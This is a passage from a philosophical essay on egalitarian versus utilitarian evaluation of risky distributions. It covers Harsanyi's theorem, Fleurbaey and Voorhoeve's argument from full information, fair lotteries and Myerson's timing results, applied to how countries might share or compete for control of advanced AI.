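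Like ex post maximin, these criteria belong to Fleurbaey's class, but their rankings match the parties' preferences more often than those of the square-root version do. Suppose a gamble always gives A 1, and gives B 1 on heads and 0 on tails. The alternative guarantees A 0.95 and B 0.45. Both parties prefer the gamble, which gives them 1 and 0.5 on average. The square-root version still ranks the guarantee higher, scoring it 0.68 and the gamble 0.63. With Gini weights of ¾ and ¼, the gamble ranks higher, since the guarantee scores 0.58 and the gamble 0.63.

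Fleurbaey proves that this agreement distinguishes the family. He extends the strong Pareto principle from equal risks to all options in which no party overtakes another from one state to the next. Only generalised Gini criteria satisfy this condition together with dominance, continuity and equal treatment of the parties. There is no limit to how much extra weight such a criterion can give the lower ranks. Replacing continuity with Hammond Equity leaves only ex post leximin.

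The philosopher Lara Buchak supports rank weights with a different argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Like Harsanyi, she imagines an evaluator who has an equal chance of being each member of society. But she thinks the evaluator should give extra weight to the worse possibilities instead of maximising expected utility. The result is a generalised Gini ranking of distributions.

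Because the weights depend on rank, people unaffected by a choice can still change which option is better. In an example from the encyclopedia, Able has 50 and Baker has 100, and a policy would give them 54 and 90. A third person, Rick, lives far away and has 70 either way. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the policy raises the score from 390 to 392. If Rick had 10 instead, the policy would lower the score from 230 to 228, because Rick would be the worst off and Able's gain would have a weight of 2 rather than 3. An evaluator would therefore need to know how well off Rick is before choosing a policy for Able and Baker.

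### Mixing prospects and outcomes

Many people would rank shared fate above the fair draw, because it creates no inequality, and the fair draw above the fixed winner, because it gives B a chance. None of the criteria in the table produces this order. Elchanan Ben-Porath, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed obtaining it with a weighted sum of an ex ante and an ex post criterion in 1997, and Thibault Gajdos and Eric Maurin made a similar proposal in 2004. With equal weights on the two maximin criteria, shared fate scores 0.5, the fair draw 0.25 and the fixed winner 0. The sure equal split stays at 0.5 and the costly one at 0.45.

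Fleurbaey complains that such mixtures add up the drawbacks of their two parts. This is true of a mixture that gives equal weight to the ex post sum and to the average square root of the parties' expected utilities. It scores the costly equal split at 0.67 and shared fate at 0.60, so it ranks the split higher even though both parties prefer shared fate and shared fate involves no inequality. It also violates dominance. Suppose that under the fixed winner, B gets 0.01 instead of nothing. The outcome is then better in both states than under the fair draw, where the loser gets 0, but the improved fixed winner scores 0.55 and the fair draw 0.60.

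The complaint is only partly right about the mixture of the two maximin criteria. When the parties share the same risk, both parts of the mixture equal the parties' common expected utility, so it ranks shared fate above the costly equal split, as the parties do. It still violates dominance, because a fixed winner that left B with 0.1 would score 0.1, below the fair draw's 0.25. A supporter of the mixture could reply that a loser who had a fair chance is better off than one who had none. If so, the utilities in the table omit the benefit of having had that chance.

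## When everyone's prospects favour an option sure to end unequally

An evaluator who prefers the costly equal split to the fair draw overrules both parties, since each expects 0.5 from the draw and only 0.45 from the split. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem implies that anyone who wants utilities to be more equal must either overrule unanimous preferences in some cases or give up a standard condition of rational choice.

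### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has three premises, which Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out precisely:

1. Each party's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. So does the evaluator's ranking.
3. The evaluator's ranking follows the strong version of the ex ante Pareto principle.

The evaluator therefore ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, with a fixed weight for each party. A gain of 0.1 to a party then counts the same whether that party has nearly everything or nothing. Harsanyi originally assumed only Pareto indifference, which, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, allows zero or negative weights. The strong Pareto principle makes every weight positive.

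Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a short proof for two people. Let *V*(*a*, *b*) be the evaluator's utility for an outcome in which A has *a* and B has *b*, with *V*(1, 1) = 1 and *V*(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two coin tosses:

- Heads gives (*a*, *b*) and tails gives (0, 0).
- Heads gives (*a*, 0) and tails gives (0, *b*).

Under both, A has an even chance of *a* or 0, and B has an even chance of *b* or 0. The Pareto principle therefore makes the two tosses equally good. Because the evaluator also maximises expected utility,

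½*V*(*a*, *b*) + ½*V*(0, 0) = ½*V*(*a*, 0) + ½*V*(0, *b*),

which means that *V*(*a*, *b*) = *V*(*a*, 0) + *V*(0, *b*).

By the definition of the utility scale, A is indifferent between *a* for certain and a gamble that yields 1 with probability *a* and 0 otherwise. If B has 0 in any case, the evaluator must be indifferent too, so *V*(*a*, 0) = *a* × *V*(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to B. The result is

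*V*(*a*, *b*) = *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*,

where *w*₁ is *V*(1, 0) and *w*₂ is *V*(0, 1).

When *a* and *b* are both 1, the two tosses are shared fate and the fair draw, so an egalitarian who thinks the fair draw is worse because it is sure to end unequally rejects the first step of the proof. Someone who accepts that step and treats the parties alike must give each a weight of ½. A certain win for A is then worth ½, the same as the sure equal split.

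The proof assumes that any combination of individual outcomes is possible, including one in which both parties have all they want. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this is harmless, since ethical theory can consider cases that never arise. The theorem also requires the parties to agree on the probabilities, and Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that it fails when they don't.

A weighted sum of utilities can still favour equal shares of control, as it does with the square-root curve. But Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020) point out in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* that the strength of this preference depends entirely on how much the parties dislike risk. The evaluator would have to be indifferent to inequality if the parties were indifferent to risk.

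*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) objects to this link for a different reason. It argues that people should be more cautious when acting for society than when acting only for themselves, whereas Harsanyi's premises give the evaluator exactly the parties' own attitude to risk. This extra caution would also count against shared fate, in which no inequality can arise, so the objection supports caution more than equality.

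### Giving up rationality or giving up Pareto

Fleurbaey and Zuber describe two ways to allow for a separate concern for equality. The evaluator can stop maximising expected utility, as Diamond proposed, or weaken the Pareto principle. Ex ante egalitarianism follows Diamond and keeps the Pareto principle in full.

Ex ante egalitarianism violates statewise dominance as well as expected utility theory. Violating expected utility theory alone may seem a small sacrifice, since many people's considered choices do the same, but statewise dominance is a much weaker condition. Suppose an ex ante egalitarian is about to choose the fair draw over the equal split, which gives less in total, and someone offers to reveal how the coin will land. The egalitarian would switch to the split whatever the answer, and so has a reason to refuse the information even if it is free.

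Fleurbaey defends dominance by imagining an adviser who shares the evaluator's values and knows how the uncertainty will resolve. The evaluator should take this adviser's advice. When one option has the better outcome in every state, the evaluator already knows what the adviser would recommend and can follow that advice.

Dominance is harder to accept if the evaluator measures how well off the parties are by their shares of control. Suppose A has the square-root curve and faces an even chance of all control or 4 percent of it. B's utility is linear, and B faces an even chance of 90 percent or 2 percent in the same two states. A values its gamble the same as a guaranteed 36 percent, while B values its own the same as a guaranteed 46 percent. Judged by shares, A therefore has the worse prospect even though it is better off in both states. Fleurbaey and Zuber prove more generally that no way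 of comparing individual situations can satisfy dominance, respect each person's attitude to risk and also ignore those attitudes when there is no risk. The five options avoid the problem because their utilities already include the parties' attitudes to risk.

### Two children and two medicines

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue for keeping dominance and giving up the ex ante Pareto principle. They begin with an American health panel that recommended against routine breast cancer screening for women in their forties in 2009. The panel judged that, for each woman, the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits. But screening would have greatly helped the women with undiagnosed cancer, who were among the worst off.

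To isolate the problem, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve imagine two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who will soon go blind. Teresa, a stranger, can prevent this with a resource she owns, but she can produce only one of two medicines and must give it to both. The equal medicine leaves each child with a considerable visual impairment. The unequal medicine leaves one with excellent sight and the other with a severe impairment, and each child is equally likely to get either result.

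| Medicine | State 1: Adam, Bill | State 2: Adam, Bill | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.8 |
| Unequal | 1, 0.65 | 0.65, 1 | 0.825, 0.825 |

Both children have better prospects with the unequal medicine, so the Pareto principle ranks it higher. Suppose Teresa knew that Adam would be the lucky one. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that she cares enough about the worse-off child to choose the equal medicine, even though this lowers total utility from 1.65 to 1.6. If she knew that Bill would be the lucky one, she would make the same choice for the same reason. One of the two will be the lucky one, so she already knows that she would choose the equal medicine if she had full information. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now.

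Teresa might try to justify the unequal medicine to each child's guardian by saying that it was the best she could do for that child, given what she knew. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that she should care about the children's real interests, and that guardians who knew the result would disagree. They test this reply with a case in which Teresa knows that Adam will be lucky but the guardians think the odds are even. Both guardians would approve of the unequal medicine, but she could hardly justify it to Bill by citing his guardian's approval, which rests on ignorance.

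The argument does not apply to many risks. If Adam were the only patient, Teresa would, with full information, want him to have the risky medicine in one state and the safe one in the other. Because that choice depends on the state, she cannot infer what to do and may follow his expected utility. The same is true when the children always gain or lose together, as in shared fate.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also extend their principle to options that are better in some states and equally good in the rest. Choosing such an option guarantees that Teresa never acts against her informed preference. In his earlier paper, Fleurbaey found this extension less compelling, because the state that occurs may be one in which the options are equally good. The case of Adam and Bill doesn't depend on the extension, since the equal medicine has the better outcome in both states.

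Anyone using the principle has to include the effects of ignorance when describing outcomes. In Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's example, a boat race is exciting only to someone who doesn't know who will win. The outcome to evaluate is watching in suspense and then seeing Oxford win, not watching with the result already known. Similarly, if two powers cooperate only while neither knows which is ahead, the outcomes should include the benefits of that cooperation.

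### The same choice over control of AI

Suppose an international body controls the computing power needed for the most advanced AI and has to decide how two countries may use it. It could run a joint project that gives each country a utility of 0.8. Or it could wait a year and let the country with the better design lead a faster project. The leader would have a utility of 1, and the other country would have a guaranteed minimum worth 0.65. If each country has an even chance of leading, both will ask for the faster project. Once the leader is known, the other country will wish the body had chosen the joint one.

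Whether the body should overrule them depends on how much it dislikes inequality. The next table gives the equally distributed equivalent of 1 and 0.65 for each way of evaluating the unequal outcome.

| Evaluation of 1 and 0.65 | Equivalent | Better project |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (utilitarian) | 0.825 | Faster |
| Square-root function | 0.816 | Faster |
| Geometric mean | 0.806 | Faster |
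| Harmonic mean | 0.788 | Joint |
| Lowest utility (maximin) | 0.65 | Joint |

The geometric mean corresponds to a logarithmic φ and the harmonic mean to φ(*u*) = −1/*u*. If φ is a power function, the joint project ranks higher only when the exponent is below about −⅓. With rank weights, the worse-off country's weight must be above 0.57. Ranking the joint project higher therefore requires a fairly strong dislike of inequality, because the losing country still does well. A much milder dislike was enough to rank the costly equal split above the fair draw, in which the loser gets nothing.

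An evaluator who uses the square root agrees with both countries in this case, but would overrule them if the joint project were worth 0.82 to each. Each country expects 0.825 from the unequal option, but the evaluator values its outcome at only 0.816 in every state. Any aversion to inequality produces some conflict of this kind, and a stronger aversion widens the range in which it occurs. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves the related general result that an evaluator who departs only slightly from the Pareto principle must still rank options by something close to a weighted sum of utilities. Someone who wants to give the worse off much greater priority must therefore be willing to overrule substantial unanimous preferences.

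### Defences of the parties' judgement

If Adam and Bill were adults with the same information as Teresa, they could both ask for the unequal medicine, and respect for their autonomy would seem to require her to agree. But Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that following poorly informed wishes promotes autonomy. They add that autonomy covers only the choices a person has a right to make, and that the medicine belongs to Teresa.

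The point about ownership is stronger, but it helps less in the case of AI. An international body that rightfully controls the computing power is in Teresa's position. But if the two countries own the computing power, an outsider who imposes the joint project interferes with their property. The doubt about uninformed wishes, on its own, would also apply to people who buy insurance or choose a career, since they too act on uncertain information. Respecting their autonomy normally includes letting them make those choices.

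Some economists connect the Pareto principle with a right to take risks and live with the consequences. Fleurbaey answers that people may be responsible for which gamble they take, but they don't control their luck. So even if the countries were held responsible for choosing the faster project, that would not be a reason to disregard which of them turns out to be unlucky.

Another defence is that chance is not a kind of ignorance. If the world is indeterministic, no guardian could know today which child will be lucky, because there is nothing yet to know. Fleurbaey replies that most practical risks come from not knowing the relevant facts, and that even in an indeterministic world, someone who knew the final state would be better informed than anyone is now. The winner of a contest over AI may depend on discoveries and decisions that nobody has made yet, so the appeal to informed guardians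 is weaker there. The argument from dominance doesn't rely on such guardians. It requires only that the allocator would make the same choice after either result, which can be true even of a coin toss that nobody could predict.

Utilitarians can reject the argument much earlier. They would choose the unequal medicine even if they knew who would be lucky, since 1.65 is more than 1.6. Harsanyi's impartial observer, who has an equal chance of being either child, would agree. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reject this approach because it treats one person's loss as if a gain to the same person in another state could make up for it. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) observes that giving everybody an equal chance of each position does not protect against extreme inequality once people know their positions. Rawls's maximin rule does protect against it.

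The case of Adam and Bill shows that egalitarians about outcomes cannot treat the fact that everyone's prospects favour an option as decisive. It is not evidence against utilitarianism, because it starts from a judgement that utilitarians don't share. A utilitarian could even use the case to reject Teresa's preference for the equal medicine, by arguing that dominance and the Pareto principle are both more plausible than that preference.

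The Pareto principle is a more plausible guide for people who act on someone else's behalf. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that if Adam and Bill had each hired Teresa to pursue his expected interests, she might have good reason to give them the medicine they both preferred. A doctor shouldn't advise a woman to have a test that is likely to do her more harm than good. But public officials are also responsible for how health is distributed. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve imagine officials moving money from other services, which give every woman a modest benefit, into equipment that makes screening less harmful. Each woman's overall prospects would be slightly worse than with no screening, but the officials might still have reason to do this because it would prevent many early deaths.

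In negotiations over AI, a country's diplomats are its agents and should ask for the faster project if it offers their country better prospects. A mediator hired by both countries is in much the same position. But an international body with its own authority and a duty to everyone affected can properly consider how the losing country will fare.

Such a body can't expect free bargaining to produce the outcome it wants. Fleurbaey illustrates this with health insurance. If illness doesn't change how much people gain from extra consumption, they won't insure against it, even at a fair price, though those who fall ill will later wish they had. An egalitarian would compensate them anyway. For the same reason, two countries free to renegotiate would replace the joint project with the faster one.

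### When only some people take a risk

Fleurbaey also presents the strongest argument against his own position. It concerns risks that only part of the population takes. Suppose the members of a group face a risk that leaves them with equal utilities in every state, while everyone outside the group has a guaranteed utility that the choice doesn't affect. It seems natural to say that one option is better than another if it gives every member of the group higher expected utility, even if the group has only one member.

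Following this condition overrules nobody. The full-information argument doesn't apply to it, because the gamble may turn out well or badly for the whole group. But the condition conflicts with even a mild preference for equality. Fleurbaey shows this with three options for Ann and Bob. The version here uses small numerical differences in place of his algebra.

| Option | Heads: Ann, Bob | Tails: Ann, Bob | Expected utility |
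|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Ann gambles | 4.01, 2 | 0.01, 2 | 2.01, 2 |
| Both share a gamble | 2.99, 2.99 | 0.99, 0.99 | 1.99, 1.99 |

Ann's gamble raises her expected utility and doesn't affect Bob, so it is better than keeping both safe. Keeping both safe is better than the shared gamble, because it gives each of them an expected utility of 2 instead of 1.99. So Ann's gamble is better than the shared one.

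On heads, Ann's gamble gives one person 4.01 and the other 2, while the shared gamble gives each 2.99. On tails, Ann's gamble gives them 0.01 and 2, while the shared gamble gives each 0.99. The total is 0.03 higher under Ann's gamble in both states, but it is distributed much less equally. Using the square root, the equally distributed equivalents of Ann's gamble are 2.92 on heads and 0.57 on tails, both lower than the shared gamble's 2.99 and 0.99. An egalitarian would therefore prefer the shared gamble in each state, so by dominance it can't be worse overall. This contradicts the earlier conclusion.

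A weaker aversion to inequality wouldn't remove the contradiction, because the difference of 0.03 can be made as small as one likes. Fleurbaey proves that dominance and respect for the risks of subgroups together imply weighted utilitarianism, meaning that there are fixed weights, none negative and not all zero, such that one option is better than another whenever its weighted sum of expected utilities is higher.

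The proof uses the equally distributed equivalent. If Ann alone takes a risk, the evaluator has to value it by her expected utility, whatever Bob has. The equivalent must then rise in a straight line with her utility when his is fixed, and with his when hers is fixed. For two people, its most general form is

*e* = *k*₀ + *k*₁*u*₁ + *k*₂*u*₂ + *k*₃*u*₁*u*₂.

When both have the same utility *x*, the equivalent is also *x*. This holds for every *x* only if *k*₀ and *k*₃ are 0 and *k*₁ and *k*₂ add up to 1, so the equivalent is a weighted average of the two utilities.

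The result is a bigger problem for egalitarians than Harsanyi's theorem because it doesn't assume that the evaluator maximises expected utility. It also uses the Pareto principle only where nobody outside the group is affected and nobody inside it does better than anyone else.

### Bystanders and the dead

Fleurbaey's criterion avoids the theorem because it violates the condition about subgroups, so people unaffected by a choice can change how the options rank. Suppose countries A and B can either share a gamble with even chances of giving both 1 or both 0, or accept a guaranteed 0.45 each. A third country, C, has the same utility whatever happens. With the square-root function, the scores are as follows.

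| C's utility | Shared gamble | Guaranteed 0.45 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C not counted | 0.50 | 0.45 | Gamble |
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.20 | Gamble |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.47 | Guarantee |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.61 | Guarantee |

The ranking changes when C's utility passes about 0.09. Including C adds a fixed term to the average of the square roots, so squaring that average no longer gives back the utilities of A and B.

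Adding more unaffected countries makes this worse. Each gamble that A and B take then changes the average only slightly, and over such a short range squaring is almost linear, so the criterion ranks their options almost exactly as the ex post sum does. Unless the bystanders have practically nothing, it ranks even a guaranteed 0.26 for each of the two above their shared gamble. Its main advantage over the ex post sum was that it followed people's prospects when they shared a risk. With billions of bystanders, it does so only when nearly everyone shares the risk.

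Generalised Gini criteria are less sensitive to Bob's utility, which affects the ranking of Ann's gamble only if she could end up above him in one state and below him in another.

In practice, the people who are certain not to be affected by a choice are the dead, so an evaluator using Fleurbaey's criterion may need to know how well past generations lived before deciding whether future ones should take a risk. Leaving the dead out avoids this, but the ranking of the same future risks could then change just because some people had died in the meantime. Fleurbaey shows that even when the subgroup condition is limited to cases in which only earlier generations are unaffected, it still rules out any aversion to inequality between generations.

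He replies that it may be reasonable to care whether our descendants fall below the level of their ancestors, a concern reflected in many principles of sustainability. He adds that leaving out the dead will rarely cause much inconsistency, because most choices about the future also affect people alive now. He also points out that ranking a risk below a safe option doesn't mean forbidding it, since the only feasible way to prevent the risk may leave everybody miserable.

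These replies make it easier to accept that a ranking can depend on how well off the dead were, but they are less convincing when the unaffected people are alive. Sustainability may explain why a generation should not risk falling below its ancestors, but not why two countries should decline a gamble they both want because a third country, which the gamble doesn't affect, is well off.

### What later theorems change

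Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, replace the ex ante Pareto principle with a weaker condition based on stochastic dominance. One gamble stochastically dominates another for a person if it never gives a higher chance of ending at or below any utility level, and gives a lower chance for at least one level. An even chance of 9 or 1 dominates an even chance of 7 or 1. An even chance of 1 or 0.65 neither dominates a guaranteed 0.8 nor is dominated by it. The condition therefore leaves Teresa free to choose the equal medicine. It also avoids the contradiction between Ann and Bob, because Ann's gamble could leave her better or worse off than safety would.

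For a fixed population of at least three, Gustafsson and colleagues combine this condition with statewise dominance and some technical assumptions. They prove that an evaluator who treats people alike must rank options by the expected value of

φ(*u*₁) + φ(*u*₂) + … + φ(*u*ₙ).

The function φ must be increasing, but it may be concave. Both the utilitarian average and the ex post sum therefore remain possible. With a concave φ, the sure equal split ranks above the fixed winner. Fleurbaey's criterion remains possible only if it is utilitarian.

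Part of the proof shows why criteria with rank weights fail. Recall the policy for Able and Baker that was worth adopting if Rick had 70 but not if he had 10. Suppose a coin toss decides which of these Rick has. Adopting the policy only when he has 70 gives the better outcome in both states, and adopting it only when he has 10 gives the worse outcome in both. But each of the three people has the same prospects under both plans, so a condition that depends only on those prospects implies that the plans are equally good. To avoid this contradiction, the ranking of outcomes for Able and Baker can't depend on how much Rick has.

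Fleurbaey could reply that the theorem assumes what he denies, that only individual prospects matter. On that assumption, shared fate and the fair draw must be equally good, even though the draw is certain to end unequally. Gustafsson and colleagues acknowledge this and prove another theorem, for populations whose size can vary, with a condition that doesn't by itself require the two options to tie. The condition applies only to people who are certain to exist, and only if all of them do at least as well under a single rearrangement of the states. No single rearrangement turns shared fate into the fair draw, because B's good result would have to move to the other state while A's stayed in place. The version of the paper titled *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (October 2023) presents this feature as a way to avoid well-known egalitarian objections.

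In Gustafsson and colleagues' motivating example, Ann exists only if a coin lands heads, with a utility of 1, while Bob exists either way. One option gives Bob 1 on heads and 7 on tails. The other gives him 9 on heads and 1 on tails. The second is a better gamble for Bob and makes no difference to Ann. An egalitarian might still prefer the first, because Ann and Bob are then equal whenever both exist. Gustafsson and colleagues regard this preference as levelling down, since the first option gives Bob worse prospects without benefiting anyone.

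Together, the conditions in this second theorem force shared fate and the fair draw to tie, though none does so alone. An evaluator who prefers shared fate therefore has to reject at least one of them, and the example of Ann and Bob makes that harder than it was in the fixed-population theorem. The ex post sum satisfies all the conditions. Its remaining drawback, which Fleurbaey objected to, is that it may reject a risk that everyone shares and wants to take.

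## Whether a fair draw makes sole control more acceptable

Some kinds of control may be impossible to divide. If neither of two rivals would share command of a decisive technology with the other, one of them will end up with all of it. This leaves only two of the five options, the fair draw and the fixed winner. Diamond preferred the draw because it gives people a "fair shake" (quoted in Bradley and Stefánsson).

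The preference is natural, but it breaks the independence axiom of expected utility theory, as Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, explain. According to this axiom, mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never changes how they rank. It makes the draw and the fixed winner equally good in three steps:

1. An evaluator who treats the parties alike is indifferent between a certain win for A and a certain win for B.
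2. Now mix each of these with a certain win for A by tossing a coin. On heads, A wins under both mixtures. On tails, A wins under one and B wins under the other.
3. These mixtures are the fixed winner and the fair draw, so the evaluator must be indifferent between them too.

One could defend the tie by pointing out that exactly one party gets the prize either way. Epstein and Segal side with Diamond and replace the axiom with two other conditions. If two lotteries are equally good, a mixture with odds of one to two must be as good as one with odds of two to one, which the axiom also implies. But if the parties disagree about which of the two is better, an even mixture must be better than either, whereas the axiom would make it only equally good. Combined with the strong Pareto principle, continuity and parties who maximise expected utility, these conditions imply that the evaluator ranks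 options by a quadratic function of the parties' expected utilities. An example is

(1 + E[*u*₁]) × (1 + E[*u*₂]).

If A wins with probability *p*, this equals 2 + *p* − *p*², which is 2 for a fixed winner and has a maximum of 2.25 at even odds. The guaranteed equal split also scores 2.25, because the function depends only on prospects.

### What an equal chance contributes

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve take two explanations of the preference for a draw from the philosopher David Wasserman. On the "prophylactic view", a draw is fairer because it prevents favouritism. On the "distributive view", a chance of winning is itself valuable, and people with equally strong claims can share it equally even when they can't share the prize.

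The explanations have different implications when everyone knows that the person deciding is impartial. Suppose Teresa has to choose between two medicines for Adam and Bill, each of which would leave one child with excellent sight and the other with a severe impairment. The first is certain to favour Adam, while the second is equally likely to favour either child. The prophylactic view implies that Teresa should be indifferent, since nobody suspects her of bias, whereas the distributive view implies that she should choose the second medicine because it gives Bill a chance.

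In most realistic cases, preventing favouritism is reason enough to want a draw for control over AI. Few institutions could award control to one power and convince the other that they had been impartial, whereas both powers can watch a coin toss. But a rule that both had accepted before knowing whom it would favour might also prevent favouritism. Only the distributive view gives a reason to prefer a draw even to an award that everyone trusts.

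That view doesn't imply that a chance makes up for losing. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a chance adds nothing to the loser's well-being once the draw is lost, but they think having had a fair chance can make the result less unfair. They don't say which view is correct, and Wasserman himself rejects the distributive one.

### Writing the chance into the outcome

The philosopher John Broome proposed keeping both Diamond's preference and the axioms by including the fairness of the process, if it matters, in the description of the outcome.

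| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Fair draw | A wins, B had an even chance | B wins, A had an even chance |
| Fixed winner | A wins, B had no chance | A wins, B had no chance |

Under this description, the draw has the fairer outcome in both states, so dominance supports it. The derivation from the independence axiom also fails, because A winning the draw is no longer the same outcome as A winning with certainty.

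Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve use these descriptions to show that the full-information argument is compatible with giving weight to fair chances. Teresa should ask whether two considerable impairments are at least as good as one excellent result and one severe impairment that followed a fair chance. An egalitarian could answer yes or no. Suppose an evaluator using Fleurbaey's criterion with the square root assigns a loser who had an even chance a utility of *c* instead of 0. The fair draw then ranks above the costly equal split when *c* is above 0.12, and above the sure equal split when *c* is above 0.17. Even a modest allowance for the loser's chance would therefore rank the draw above both splits.

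Broome's proposal may leave the axioms with nothing to rule out. An evaluator who preferred a 70–30 draw to an even one could include "A had a 70 percent chance" in the description of the outcome and appear consistent. They could hide any other violation in the same way. The obvious safeguard is to include a feature only if it gives a good reason to prefer one outcome to another. But the two views disagree about whether a fair chance gives such a reason once nobody suspects favouritism. The axioms can't settle that disagreement, because applying them requires first deciding which features to include.

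The redescribed outcomes are also hard to fit into Harsanyi's theorem, which relies on lotteries that can assign any outcome to any state, including lotteries that give one outcome for certain. No lottery can guarantee that B loses after having had an even chance, because if B is certain to lose, B never had a chance. Bradley and Stefánsson likewise question whether anyone can redescribe outcomes to fit Diamond's judgement without contradiction.

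Bradley and Stefánsson try to explain why a fair draw might be better by considering what chances are worth to the people who hold them. An even chance of a kidney may be worth more to a patient than half the value of the kidney. Suppose control is worth 1 to either of two parties, and an even chance of it is worth 0.55 to each. The draw would then provide 1.1 in total and a fixed winner only 1, so even a utilitarian would choose the draw. But the same reasoning can favour the fixed winner. On some theories that depart from expected utility, a cautious party might value an even chance at only 0.4, which would reduce the draw's total to 0.8. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore favour a theory in which people can value chances for their own sake as well as for the prize.

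### When the loser asks for another toss

Suppose the coin lands heads and A wins. Under the ex ante egalitarian formula, A's win now scores 0.25, while a new toss would score 0.5. An evaluator who reapplied the formula after each toss would therefore keep tossing, and nobody would ever exercise control.

The formula scores a new toss higher than the current result unless the toss destroys at least half of the prize, so smaller losses would not prevent another toss. If each toss after the first destroyed 10 percent of the remaining prize, three more tosses would reduce each party's expected utility, as judged at the start, from 0.5 to about 0.36, and both would have preferred to stop after one. The formula follows the parties' unanimous preferences in any single choice, but a series of such choices can leave both with worse prospects.

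Egalitarians face this problem even when control can be divided. Suppose a fair coin determines how much each party values control. If it lands heads, full control is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, and if it lands tails, the values are reversed. Each party's utility is proportional to its share. An egalitarian who decides after the toss will divide control so that each party gets 0.75. An egalitarian who decides before the toss can promise full control to whichever party turns out to value it more, which gives each an expected 1.5. A utilitarian would give full control to that party whether deciding before or after the toss.

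Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proves two theorems about this difference. If the parties' expected utilities must be the same whether society chooses before or after the uncertainty resolves, the only Pareto optimal rule is utilitarian. A weaker condition requires only that choosing early never makes anyone's prospects worse. Only the utilitarian and egalitarian rules meet this condition if we also assume that removing options nobody would have chosen doesn't affect the choice. An egalitarian who wants the gains from planning early therefore has to keep to the plan after the uncertainty resolves.

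The most natural answer to B's request for another toss is that B has already had a chance. The reasoning comes from Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, who argue that a chance still contributes to fairness after it has failed. A plan to toss again only if A wins would give B a 75 percent chance overall and, judged from the start, would score 0.47 on the ex ante egalitarian formula, less than the 0.5 for a single toss.

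*Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment* (Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2022) includes past chances by multiplying the equally distributed equivalent of each outcome by a factor that equals 1 if the parties' initial prospects were equal and is lower if they weren't. Applied to the five options with square roots throughout, this formula gives the fair draw 0.25 and the fixed winner about 0.24. The factor stays the same after the coin lands, so tossing again gains nothing, and any loss it causes is a reason to stop. But the fair chance adds very little here, and the draw remains far below the 0.45 of the costly equal split.

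Anyone who counts past chances must decide how far back to look. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve refer only to "a relevant point in time". If A is already certain to win, it could argue that history was itself a lottery, in which B might have become the richer country with the better laboratories. That argument would make every fixed winner the winner of an earlier lottery. A defender of fair chances has to count chances only from some later point, perhaps when the parties first had claims to the technology.

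A past chance of winning can also count against someone who has lost. Suppose Alice and Bob are deciding where to live. Alice's utility would be 0.5 in Atlanta and 0.2 in either Boston or California, while Bob's would be 0.2 in Atlanta, 0.6 in Boston and 1 in California. If they rank options by the sum of the square roots of their expected utilities, they prefer Boston to Atlanta, by 1.22 to 1.15. Now suppose Bob has an 80 percent chance of a job in California, and they will move there if he gets it. The plan scores 1.43 if their fallback is Atlanta and 1.41 if it is Boston. They therefore agree to live in Atlanta if he doesn't get the job, because he will probably get his first choice.

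If the job falls through, Bob loses both California and Boston. He may object that he has to live with this outcome and that having had a chance at California does him no good. Alice can reply that he accepted the plan when he still had that chance. They would have less need for such a plan if Bob could compensate her whenever he got the job. Similarly, past chances at control of AI matter most when the winner can't share what it has won.

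### How a race differs from a draw

A race for control rarely gives the competing parties equal chances. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a transition to advanced AI could reshuffle wealth and power. It could resemble an ordinary lottery, where people with more tickets can expect to win more, or a draw in which everybody's name goes into an urn and each person takes over the position of whoever they draw. The second kind benefits the poor on average, at the expense of present elites.

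A race is closer to the ticket lottery when money, chips and existing laboratories raise the chance of winning. The next table shows how unequal odds affect the ex ante egalitarian score, again using the square root.

| A's chance of winning | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.40 |
| 99% | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.25 |

Once A's chance exceeds 80 percent, even an evaluator who looks only at prospects should prefer the equal split, despite its losses. The race looks worse when the evaluator also counts parties outside it. With ten parties, a fair draw among all of them scores 0.1 and a fixed winner scores 0.01. An even race between two of them scores only 0.02, because the other eight have no chance.

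Unequal odds might be defensible if the leader had earned them. The distributive view calls for equal chances only when claims are equally strong, so a party that had done more to make the technology safe might deserve better odds. But the odds in a race depend on anything that helps a party win, including inherited wealth and neglect of safety, so they would match the strength of the parties' claims only by coincidence.

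Even odds in a race may also reflect only ignorance, since one laboratory might already have made the decisive discovery without anyone else knowing. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve mention an argument by the philosopher Michael Otsuka that objective chances may contribute more to fairness than subjective ones. If so, a coin toss would be fairer than such a race, even though an outsider would put the odds at 50–50 in both.

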